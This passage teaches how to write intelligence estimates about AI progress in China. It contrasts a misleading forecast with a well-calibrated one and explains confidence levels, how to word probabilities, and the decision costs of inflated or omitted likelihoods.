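The two paragraphs below report the same analysis. It uses the milestone from the worked example, a Chinese AI system that can do month-long research projects, and the range of 15 to 39 months suggested there for an office with no record of its own. Here is the misleading version:

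> We assess with high confidence that China could have AI capable of advanced research as early as March 2028. Multiple sources place Chinese laboratories only three to six months behind their American competitors, and Beijing aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The wording could mislead the minister even though an analyst could defend every clause. March 2028 is the early end of the range, with only a 10% chance of the milestone arriving by then, and "could" doesn't convey this. "High confidence" is attached to a possibility, but many readers will take it to mean a high probability. Nobody could test "advanced research". The multiple sources may all repeat one comparison, and an aim for 2030 looks like a forecast next to a date. If the minister comes away with a 90% chance for March 2028 when the analyst believes 10%, her expected Brier score is 0.73 instead of 0.09.

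A sound version takes more room:

> The milestone is reached when a developer based in China publicly releases an AI system that completes at least half of a set of month-long AI research projects without human help. [Named government laboratory] will write the projects and run the tests. There is an 80% chance that the milestone will be reached between March 2028 and March 2030. It is very unlikely (about 6%) by December 2027, unlikely (about 35%) by December 2028 and very likely (about 85%) by December 2029. This office has low confidence in these figures because they rest on public tests of easier tasks and it has no scored record of such forecasts. New results could move the December 2028 figure to anywhere between 20% and 50% within a year. The main alternative is that a Chinese laboratory has the capability earlier and keeps it secret. This office puts the chance of a hidden program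 nine months ahead at 20%, which raises the chance that the capability exists by December 2028 to about 45%. This office would raise its estimate if Chinese models were measured at less than three months behind the best American models, and lower it if they were more than 12 months behind. It would need a new estimate if American companies stopped releasing stronger models.

The 20% and the possible movements are examples, and a real office would have to supply its own. The confidence level is in a separate sentence from the likelihoods, as Directive 203 requires.

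A busy minister may read only one line, and the best line to offer is "about one chance in three by the end of 2028." The agencies used a compact format in a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, setting out four scenarios for the next year in a single figure, each with a rough probability and two or three short explanations. Friedman and Zeckhauser found no other estimate among 379 that gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes.

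### Which AI claims can carry high confidence

High confidence requires repeated measurement or a scored record of similar judgments. For AI, this limits high confidence mostly to claims about the present and near future.

| Claim | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On broad sets of tests, the best public Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, not years | high | separate measurements with different methods agree |
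| A Chinese developer will match today's best public American model on such tests within two years | high | the lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023 |
| The lag will still be in that range at the end of 2027 | moderate | export controls, distillation or American release policy could change it |
| A Chinese system will do month-long research projects between March 2028 and March 2030 | low | nobody has scored a set of forecasts of this kind |
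| China has a secret program well ahead of its public models | low | outsiders can test only what developers release |
| China will reach human-level AI before the United States | low | no forecast of human-level AI has come due, and the answer depends on a lag that may change |

These confidence levels are separate from the probability of each claim. An analyst may think China is unlikely to lead in human-level AI and still have low confidence in her estimate. She should always state her reason beside the level, because "low" can mean that the evidence is thin but will improve next month, or that it will stay thin for years.

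### False alarms and missed warnings

If analysts warn of a Chinese breakthrough that doesn't come, a government may waste money on emergency programs or press its own laboratories to cut safety testing to stay ahead. If they fail to warn of a real one, the government's networks may face AI-assisted attacks with no defenses ready. An analyst who thinks the second error is worse will be tempted to write 20% when she believes the probability is 6%.

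Analysts who inflate a probability take a decision away from the minister and make it badly. Suppose a defense plan costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the milestone arrived by December 2027. The plan is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. At the analysts' real estimate of 6%, it would prevent only $0.6 billion of damage on average, so the minister should turn it down. At an inflated 20%, she buys it and overpays. A second plan, which costs $100 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage, is worth buying at anything above 2%, so the real estimate already justified it. No single inflated number can be right for both plans. A minister who learns that her analysts inflate their figures will start to discount all of them, including the accurate ones.

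In their 2002 estimate on Iraq, US agencies wrote that the country had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction, without saying how probable this was. This is the best-known case of leaving out the likelihood altogether. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that policymakers already knew how dangerous an Iraqi bomb would be. Policymakers lacked the probability, so they could easily interpret the estimate to fit what they already believed.

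Analysts should consider the consequences of a possibility when deciding whether to include it in the estimate, how much space to give it and how carefully to work out its likelihood. They can then describe the possible damage in a separate sentence, as Abbot Smith thought the agencies had meant to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

Small probabilities need the most care, because officials sometimes treat them as zero and sometimes overreact to a vivid threat. In Directive 203, "remote" falls in the lowest band, which covers probabilities from 1% to 5%. A plan that costs $1 billion and would prevent $30 billion of damage is worth buying if the probability of that damage is 5% but not if it is 1%, so a minister needs more than the word "remote" to decide.
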